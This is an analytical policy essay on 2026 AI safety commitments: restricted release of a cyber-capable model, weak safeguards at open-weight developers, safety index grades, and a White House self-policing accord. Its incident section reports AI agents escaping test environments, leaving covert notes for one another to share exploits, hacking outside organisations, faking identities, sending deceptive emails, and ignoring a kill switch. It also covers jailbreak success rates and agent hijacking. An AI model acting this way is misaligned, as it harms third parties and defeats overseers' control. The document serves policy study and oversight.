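| Security experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Experts confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
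| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The reported flaws include some that experts hadn't checked, because certain maintainers asked to see the raw findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details.

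Anthropic had reasonable explanations for the low number. Security researchers usually give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and much of that period remained. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would also help attackers. But the company conceded that the number reflected a real problem, since maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

Slow reporting may matter even more than slow patching. If the experts' results hold for the rest, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 in the 45 days since its April announcement, or over a longer period if it started earlier. At that pace, reporting all of them would take at least eleven months. Patching takes another two weeks on average, and by convention researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. Details of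 the last flaws would therefore be safe to publish in about May 2027, by which time open-weight models might have caught up.

More recent figures suggest that the work has sped up. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly disclosed by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. Before the Mythos announcement, the most they had disclosed in a month was about 490. They disclosed around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Not every disclosed flaw has been fixed, but software makers usually wait until they have a patch before disclosing one. Epoch AI's count is also better evidence than Anthropic's because it comes from public records.

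But it doesn't show that the restricted model was responsible, because companies were suddenly spending far more money and attention on finding flaws, and earlier models could have found many of them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already examined the code.

Defenders also fixed many flaws with publicly available models. Anthropic says that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reported in April that its security tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 75 open-source patches, since a company can fix its own code much faster than a volunteer can respond to a stranger's report. But they suggest that a shortage of people to check and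 repair code held defenders back more than a lack of access to the best model did.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview improved most clearly at building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. This may strengthen the case for restricting its release. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, although a working exploit helps them confirm that a flaw is real. Attackers need to both find and exploit flaws, so withholding the model from the public probably hindered them more than it hindered defenders who had to use older models.

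### Did open-weight progress make the restriction pointless?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker with poor technical discipline who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Neither is a frontier model any more, and Uren thinks the hacker could now get equivalent help from an open-weight model on his own computer. He concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5, mostly by making computer systems more secure.

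Uren is right about routine hacking, which never required a model as good as Mythos Preview. The April restriction could do nothing about attackers already succeeding with older tools. But his conclusion doesn't follow for the more advanced abilities Anthropic withheld, since open-weight models still seemed to lack them in October.

His recommendation also requires time, because organisations can't secure their systems overnight. Uren and the supporters of restriction agree that the restricted abilities will eventually become widely available. They disagree about whether a delay of a few months makes much difference, which depends on how much defenders get done during the delay.

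The benefit of a restricted release can outlast the restriction because flaws fixed during it stay fixed. If a model can find 100 flaws in a program, and the program's makers fix 80 before attackers get a similarly capable model, 20 remain for attackers to find. The benefit is smaller where programmers keep adding new flaws or users never install updates. Months of patching therefore help most with widely used software that updates itself, such as browsers, and least with old equipment in factories and hospitals.

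The case for restriction would be much weaker if the gap before an unguarded model arrived fell to a few weeks, because maintainers couldn't finish an ordinary cycle of reporting and patching in that time.

### Commercial motives

Restricted release can also be good business. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic had little to lose by holding the model back while it outperformed competitors, and could gain publicity while preparing to sell it. Free credits introduce large companies to a product they may later pay for. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* notes that selective access let both companies earn money from risky abilities while they considered going public.

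Anthropic also gave up less than it might seem. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version of Mythos generally available. Still, Anthropic could presumably have sold a public version to many customers during those nine weeks.

The patches are just as useful if the motive was mixed, but the motive affects how long we should expect the practice to last. If a company sacrifices little by restricting a model only while it is ahead of its rivals, competition should shorten the restrictions. The timing of Fable 5 raises some suspicion. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

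Anthropic may simply have been finishing those safeguards when it wrote this. It says it doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. It also says outside testers, including the US and British governments, took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break them, and that nobody found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. But the company decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, while a rival was already selling a model with comparable skills.

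### Who gets the defensive tools

Selective access also gives a few AI companies power over everyone else's security. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview. A security firm without access could do good work and still lose business to a competitor that had it. Google published no criteria for who could use its cyber model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

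OpenAI raised a similar objection in April, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed clear criteria and automated identity checks instead. This system is fairer in principle and reached far more people than Anthropic's. But OpenAI still chose which vetted users got its most permissive model, and admitting thousands of people makes it more likely that an attacker gains access or steals someone's account.

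Anthropic defends its choice of partners by pointing to the number of people who rely on their software. It estimates that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes Windows, for example, customers who have never heard of Mythos benefit. But such fixes don't help a hospital with software it wrote or configured itself, and the first group of partners included few organisations from healthcare, power or water. About 200 organisations had such tools after the June expansion, and Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need them.

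## Developers outside the commitments: open-weight and smaller labs

Many developers of open-weight models have made none of the joint commitments or haven't delivered on them. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the risks that Chinese AI poses to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight models. Some of them, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai and France's Mistral did sign, but neither has published a safety framework. AISI estimates that the best of these developers' models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months.

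Critics could accuse such developers of free-riding by spending less on safeguards than the leading developers do, benefiting from the reputation the leaders protect, using the safety methods they publish, or training on the outputs of their models. There is good evidence that some developers spend less on safeguards, but much less evidence that they benefit from the leaders' reputation or train on their models' outputs. Using published safety methods is common and mostly harmless.

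### Saving the cost of safeguards

The clearest evidence comes from tests of GLM-5.2, the model that Z.ai released in June 2026. SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve research or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Yet SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability.

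CAISI tested the same model, GLM-5.2, for the US government and found some safeguards. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose, so an attacker can get help by leaving the purpose out. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

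These results understate how easily someone could misuse the model, because CAISI tested it with its built-in refusals intact, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals.

A high refusal rate also has a drawback. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for its defence after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overstate such defensive benefits, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Even so, a test that counts only refusals would give the commercial model the better score in the Hugging Face case.

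Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This was apparently not enough, since *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in late September that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

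Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they chose the attacks and the comparison. They say GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, a more alarming claim than Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag. But their finding about safeguards fits what CAISI and SaferAI found in the previous model.

Anthropic's early classifiers added about 24 percent to the computing power needed to run a model. If a service cost $124 to run with them, a developer that left them out would spend $100, a saving of 19 percent. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), so a lack of classifiers could explain only part of the difference.

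The larger savings are probably in staff, testing and time. A thorough set of tests for dangerous abilities costs a small developer about as much as a large one. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, roughly a thousandth of the combined annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026. The burden is therefore heavier for Z.ai, but it could probably have raised the money for safety work, since CAISI reports that its market value was $65 billion in July.

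Z.ai is also exempt from the main duties under California's SB 53, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI says Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, the company would first pass the threshold in 2028. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking risks also leaves out open-source models.

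### Reputation, published methods and copied outputs

Small developers could also gain from the leaders' caution if it maintains public trust in AI and prevents harsher laws. This is plausible but very hard to measure. Nobody knows, for example, how much a customer's trust in DeepSeek depends on what Anthropic does. Leading developers can also harm the whole industry's reputation. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's models, and any distrust it caused may have affected companies that had nothing to do with it.

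It is much easier to find developers and researchers using safety methods that others published. For example, Anthropic built a set of tests in which a model working as an office agent gets the chance to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. *From 8B to frontier* ran a public version of these tests on 22 models and classified about 7,000 responses. Anthropic had already paid to design the tests and lost nothing when others used them.

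Leading developers publish such methods partly so that others will use them, so it would be odd to call this free-riding. Smaller developers publish safety tools too. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A business that runs an open-weight model can add Shieldstral as a filter, but someone who runs the model to commit crimes won't.

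Training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, may be the most harmful form of free-riding. A developer sends a leading model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model gains some of the original's ability for much less than the original research cost. It doesn't gain the original's classifiers, which are separate systems, and it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the developer keeps examples of refusals in the training data. If the developer removes them, the careful company will have helped to create a capable model that lacks the safeguards it built for its own.

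The evidence that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from other companies' models is weak. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked for comment. Similar answers alone wouldn't prove it, because the internet now contains a great deal of text written by other companies' models. Records from OpenAI or Anthropic showing who queried their models would be much better evidence.

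### Developers that reject the leaders' view of risk

A developer that thinks safety work is unnecessary may behave exactly like a free-rider, but a deal in which everyone does a share of the work won't persuade it to join.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on that power. It also argued that businesses can build whatever safety controls they need into an open-weight model.

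Businesses that deploy an open-weight model have a lot of control over how safely it behaves. In an experiment that preceded *From 8B to frontier*, permissive instructions from whoever set up the model raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, from 18 to 68 percent. Better instructions can presumably make such a model safer, but Mistral can't intervene if a business that has the weights carelessly makes it much worse.

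Mistral's scepticism also doesn't excuse it from its promise at Seoul, which it was free to decline if it thought the risks exaggerated.

Other developers accept that their models could be dangerous but disagree about how to measure the danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model's risk with that of models already available. Under its framework, a model's hacking risk is "Limited" if the model doesn't materially add to the threats from comparable open-weight models. The risk is "Critical" only if the model contributes decisively to serious harm that people couldn't have caused with a released open model, or with a frontier model that lacks robust safeguards. Irregular, an outside AI security firm, tested Beam and found it roughly level with comparable open-weight models, able to help with standard attacks but not to carry out a difficult intrusion by itself.

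This approach makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model that gives attackers nothing new protects nobody. But when many developers use it, the model with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them. Suppose each of five successive open-weight models is 20 percent better at hacking than the one before. Each increase looks small, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as good as the model they started from. In this way, Z.ai's weak safeguards could loosen another developer's obligations even if that developer follows its own framework exactly.

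A developer can also reasonably argue that its model isn't yet capable enough to need expensive safeguards. In July the American and British AI institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in a browser component. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models did so on about 20 tasks on average. Moonshot may have saved money by doing less to prevent its model from being used for hacking, but at that point it probably put few people at risk.

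### Are the weaker developers catching up?

If the leaders' example spreads, other developers' safety practices should improve over time. The White House scores come from a single round, so they can't be used to measure change. The Future of Life Institute has graded the same eight developers in two consecutive editions of its index, the first using evidence up to November 8, 2025, and the second up to June 3, 2026. Its scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

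| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
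| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | n/a | No |

Over these seven months, the top three developers' scores barely moved, with their average going from 2.35 to 2.32. Four of the other five fell, and that group's average dropped from 1.08 to 0.84. The gap between the groups grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5.

The scores come from a panel of outside experts, with eight members in winter and seven in summer. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from its publications, safety benchmarks, news reports and the survey. In summer they organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each reviewer grades some or all of the areas, giving a company one letter grade per area, and can decide which indicators matter most. The institute averages the reviewers' grades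 for each area, then averages the six results.

Small changes in score mean very little. Six reviewers served on both panels, two left and one joined, and that turnover could easily move a score by a tenth of a point. The summer edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use. These fall under "current harms", where xAI already had an F, so they can't explain its fall. DeepSeek's grade in that area dropped from D+ to D-, but its grades also fell in three other areas.

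The survey may explain some of the larger changes. Meta answered it for the first time and rose, while xAI stopped answering and fell. Sixteen of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which counts towards the governance grade, and answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing. xAI's grades dropped most in these two areas, from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, so the survey doesn't explain all of its improvement. DeepSeek skipped the survey both times, so its fall must have another cause.

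More fundamentally, the institute relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and can't verify it, so developers that publish little get low grades however carefully they work. In one of the six areas, "existential safety", the institute also looks for a plan to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. Every developer outside the top three got an F in this area in both editions. If a company doubts this danger, its F reflects a disagreement with the reviewers as well as a lack of preparation.

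Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source developers. At least one indicator does, because it rewards companies for stopping users from removing safeguards through further training, which a company that gives away its weights can't do reliably. But Mistral could publish a safety framework, adopt a whistleblowing policy and answer a survey without closing any of its models. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

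### What Chinese developers do without published frameworks

Grades based on company documents are most likely to mislead when the companies are Chinese. Much of what Western developers promise voluntarily is a legal duty in China, so Chinese developers have less reason to publish their own policies. In the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute cited China's binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and its voluntary national standards for managing AI risks. It concluded that on some indicators these gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones. In the United States, by contrast, labelling was one of the voluntary White House commitments.

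To reduce bias, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and draft rules for each area. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that the Carnegie Endowment compared with the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek has not signed the international commitments, but it has accepted similar ones at home.

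Chinese researchers also test for many of the same dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers hacking, manipulation, and models that deceive the people overseeing them, and proposes ways to reduce these risks. The laboratory uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable dangers, much like the capability thresholds in Western frameworks. But the laboratory is a research institute, and its red lines don't oblige Z.ai or DeepSeek to withhold a model.

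These companies take some safety measures even though they lack frameworks. In its two editions, the institute credits Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and with some preparation for incidents and for risks from its internal use of AI. Alibaba helped write the national standards on watermarking, and DeepSeek has contributed to standards on frontier risks.

CAISI found good safety work of another kind when it tested GLM-5.2 against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 publicly known methods CAISI tried succeeded. Its automated system for inventing new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

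GLM-5.2's protection against hijacking contrasts with how readily it builds exploits, as we would expect if Z.ai were a free-rider. That protection benefits Z.ai's customers, who might otherwise go elsewhere. Refusing to help hackers mostly benefits strangers, so a company gains little by spending money on it.

Chinese law does little to correct this. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of biology or hacking. Z.ai's strategy for the most extreme risks, which the index's reviewers called "complete passivity", is to follow government guidance, so it can be no better than that guidance.

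The safeguards on Western models can also fail. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., 2026) found that American and Chinese models were all highly vulnerable to deliberate attacks. The non-profit Far.ai later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI, which both signed at Seoul, can at least repair a closed model after someone finds a jailbreak, whereas Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

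### When a few developers pay for everyone

A simple example shows why a few developers might do safety work together while the rest stay out. Suppose there are ten equal developers, and each can do a piece of safety work, such as building a test that everyone can use or taking a precaution that prevents a scandal from damaging the whole industry. The work costs the developer that does it 2.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1.

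| Developers doing the work | Gain for each of them | Gain for each of the others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | n/a | 75 |

A developer that acts alone gives up 2.5 and gets back 1, a net loss of 1.5. If three act together, each receives 3, 1 from each developer's work, for a net gain of 0.5. The seven outsiders also receive 3 each but give up nothing. Everyone would be better off if all ten took part, but each developer would gain most by staying out while the others did the work.

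This makes the group of three fragile. Any member that leaves while the other two carry on gains 2 instead of 0.5. But if the agreement lapses as soon as anyone leaves, the work stops and a member that leaves gains nothing, so each member does better by staying.

With three members, the threat to stop if one leaves is believable, because the remaining two would lose 0.5 each by continuing. It stops being believable with four members, because the remaining three would still gain 0.5 each by continuing, so they probably would. The fourth member can therefore leave and gain 3 instead of 1.5. The agreement then shrinks back to three members and achieves only 22.5 of the possible 75.

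The ten developers could agree in writing to end the whole arrangement if any of them left, but the other nine would then each have to give up a gain of 6.5 to punish the one that did. A developer that doubted they would do so would leave. A law or a contract with real penalties for leaving would solve the problem.

A clause that makes a company's safety commitment depend on its rivals' conduct can be a loophole, but it can also be useful. It lets the company promise to do its share without fear of being the only one, and it makes clear to the other members that their own withdrawal would end the arrangement. To serve these purposes, the clause has to depend on what the other members do. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safety doesn't meet this condition, because a careless developer outside the arrangement could release the company from it.

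The example assumes that all ten developers value the work equally. Suppose one of them shares Mistral's doubts and values each developer's work at only 0.2. Even if all ten took part, it would gain 2 and give up 2.5, so it would not join an agreement on these terms, however well the others enforced the rules. It would take part only if it changed its mind about the risk or a government compelled it to.

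If a single unguarded model is enough to cause a disaster, safeguards at nine developers may achieve almost nothing until the tenth adopts them too. No developer can then free-ride, because one that stays out loses the protection as well. Ten developers that all feared the disaster would have good reason to cooperate if they trusted one another, but one that doubted the risk could undo the others' efforts.

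If developers differ in size, they may need no agreement. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large member of a group may get enough of the benefit to pay for something by itself. In the example, each piece of work costs 2.5 and produces total benefits of 10. If developers received those benefits in proportion to their size, one with 40 percent of the industry would receive 4, a net gain of 1.5 from doing the work alone. The small developers would share the other 6 without paying. Any developer with more than a quarter of the industry would gain from doing the work alone.

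Concentration can therefore help safety even when nobody follows the leaders' example. OpenAI and Anthropic each average a little over a quarter of the generative AI market by revenue, which is just enough to break even in this example, but OpenAI had only about 11 percent of computing power at the end of 2025, which is too little. The break-even point depends on invented numbers, but the leaders' actions fit the general idea. They helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which small developers can use, and a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year can easily afford that even if nobody else contributes.

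Olson's argument is much weaker for sacrifices that grow with the size of the company. A test costs a large developer about as much as a small one, but a year without new models costs the large developer far more, and its rivals can take its customers in the meantime. Anthropic has kept its biological filters without waiting for other developers, but it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

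## The September 2026 accord between six companies and the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Five of the signatories are frontier developers, and Nvidia is mainly a chip designer. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, and it commits each company to four things:

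1. Run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. These should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other computer systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well.
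4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they accepted that these steps might eventually become law but committed to taking them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own.

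*‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. The idea grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then helped win over other executives. Fourteen months earlier, Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted. Meta may prefer terms it writes itself, but a series of security incidents had also made it harder for any developer to avoid making commitments.

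### The incidents behind the accord

The worst incident came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to an account relayed by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, OpenAI's researchers traced the attack back to early May. AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The repository gradually became a kind of message board, where they shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

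Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did much the same after Irregular, the security firm running the test, misconfigured the environment. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards.

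In the week before the accord, OpenAI paused testing because an agent hadn't responded to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

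The four duties would probably help with some of these problems. An auditor can check directly whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, although in Meta's case the auditor would also have had to inspect a contractor. If the New York Times is right about OpenAI, a board committee could also have helped, because staff could have reported to someone other than the executives who dismissed their warnings. But an annual audit could easily have missed the agents' message board, which grew for about two months inside OpenAI's own systems.

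Outside evaluators also create risks, since two of these cases happened during tests that Irregular and the British institute were running. An auditor that tests dangerous models needs controls at least as good as the developer's.

### Who audits, and against what standard

The accord lets companies choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and it sets no penalty for a breach, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. It also doesn't define an acceptable control. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a company's policy is for staff to read one in every hundred of its agents' logs, and they do, the control is operating as intended, however much they miss. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write.

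Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That is a slightly unfair description of the accord, which requires an independent auditor. The remark fits the companies' meetings better, since the signatories will set their own standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body that would certify auditors, which could make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

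The accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it contains no capability thresholds and no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A signatory could have excellent controls, a diligent auditor and a well-informed board and still release such a model.

But the accord does address auditing, where safety frameworks were weakest. Few frameworks described even internal audits, and California's lawmakers dropped independent audits from SB 53, so on paper the signatories have promised something the state's law doesn't require. How much the accord changes depends on the company, because some had already taken or promised several of its steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Two weeks earlier, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

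The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes the most detailed case for this approach. It argues that audits can find a flaw in a company's process before anyone gets hurt, and that letting companies pick their auditors avoids the rigidity of government licensing. Audit records would also help a court decide whether a company had been reckless or had a genuine accident.

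Critics doubt that companies will police themselves well enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. The French lawyer Eric Barbry called the audit the accord's strongest measure but said it wouldn't stop such incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

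Pascal and Cato disagree about regulation, but audits and liability could reinforce each other. A company that knows its audit reports may be used in court has more reason to fix the problems they describe. It also has a reason to want vague reports, which is another argument for requiring auditors to publish at least a summary.

The signatories disagree about what they agreed to. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the summer's incidents. It probably didn't displace a federal law, at least not immediately, since Trump had promised that morning not to restrict AI and Congress was already deadlocked.

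### The companies that didn't sign

More than 30 people sat around the table with Trump, but only six companies signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, as did executives from the chip designer AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

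The accord covers the most important American developers. Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers that signed it were using about 38 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The accord covers cloud companies much less well, since only two of the five hyperscalers, Google and Meta, signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, build their own models and run other developers' models for customers. OpenAI's auditor could therefore approve everything OpenAI does without examining the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft operates.

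Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the accord, though both signed the 2023 commitments and have published safety frameworks. Had they joined, they could have passed its terms on to many smaller developers through their cloud contracts.

No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Mistral. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier developer ignored the accord, and the text does not cover that case. More pledges by the same companies, such as the Dumfries House Principles, which share many of the same signatories, do not solve this.

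### Government testing under unpublished rules

The government also tests some models before release, under a separate voluntary arrangement. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which set up a review for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the policy.

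Officials then spent two months writing the detailed framework. In early August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which accepted it. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it from leaks, most of which Nolan collected.

The framework lets a developer hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in as close to its final form as possible. Officials from several agencies test it in a high-security environment and log everyone's access in detail. The developer's own staff reportedly face limits on using the model during the review. A covered model must be closed, show state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said the last two terms had no clear definition. Trump's order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide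 which models qualify and lets officials classify the tests used to decide.

Limiting staff access is a useful addition, because most earlier proposals ignored the risks from models that a company uses only internally. But it comes late, since a review that begins when a model is nearly ready for launch would probably have missed the notes OpenAI's agents were passing to one another in May and an unreleased model's part in the July attack.

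The review also slows the companies that volunteer for it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, a developer that waits the full 30 days gives up roughly a quarter of its lead. The delay is easier to accept if a developer's closest rivals wait too, which may be one reason the large companies agreed to the framework together.

Open-weight models appear to be left out, although those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the models that worry Washington most. Nolan reports that the exclusion might help smaller companies catch up, since they face fewer obstacles, or might hurt them, because cautious customers could prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model.

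People who otherwise want very different policies have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that supports enforceable federal rules, objected that rules protecting the public don't work if only technology companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about excessive regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill that would give the job to a civilian agency whose decisions the public could question.

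There are good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. Developers that saw the test questions could train their models on them, and a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding how officials define a covered model or who gets early access to it.

### Whether unpublished rules can spread

Safety frameworks spread partly because any developer could read its rivals' policies and borrow from them. A developer can't copy the government's review this way, because it doesn't know the thresholds or the tests. Employees who change jobs may take some of that knowledge with them, but probably not the classified parts.

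The unpublished rules could still affect other companies through their customers. If a bank decided to buy only government-reviewed models, every supplier would want a review. But an open-weight developer that couldn't get one would lose the bank's business even if its model was safe. The rules would then shift sales towards the leaders without improving anyone else's safety practice.

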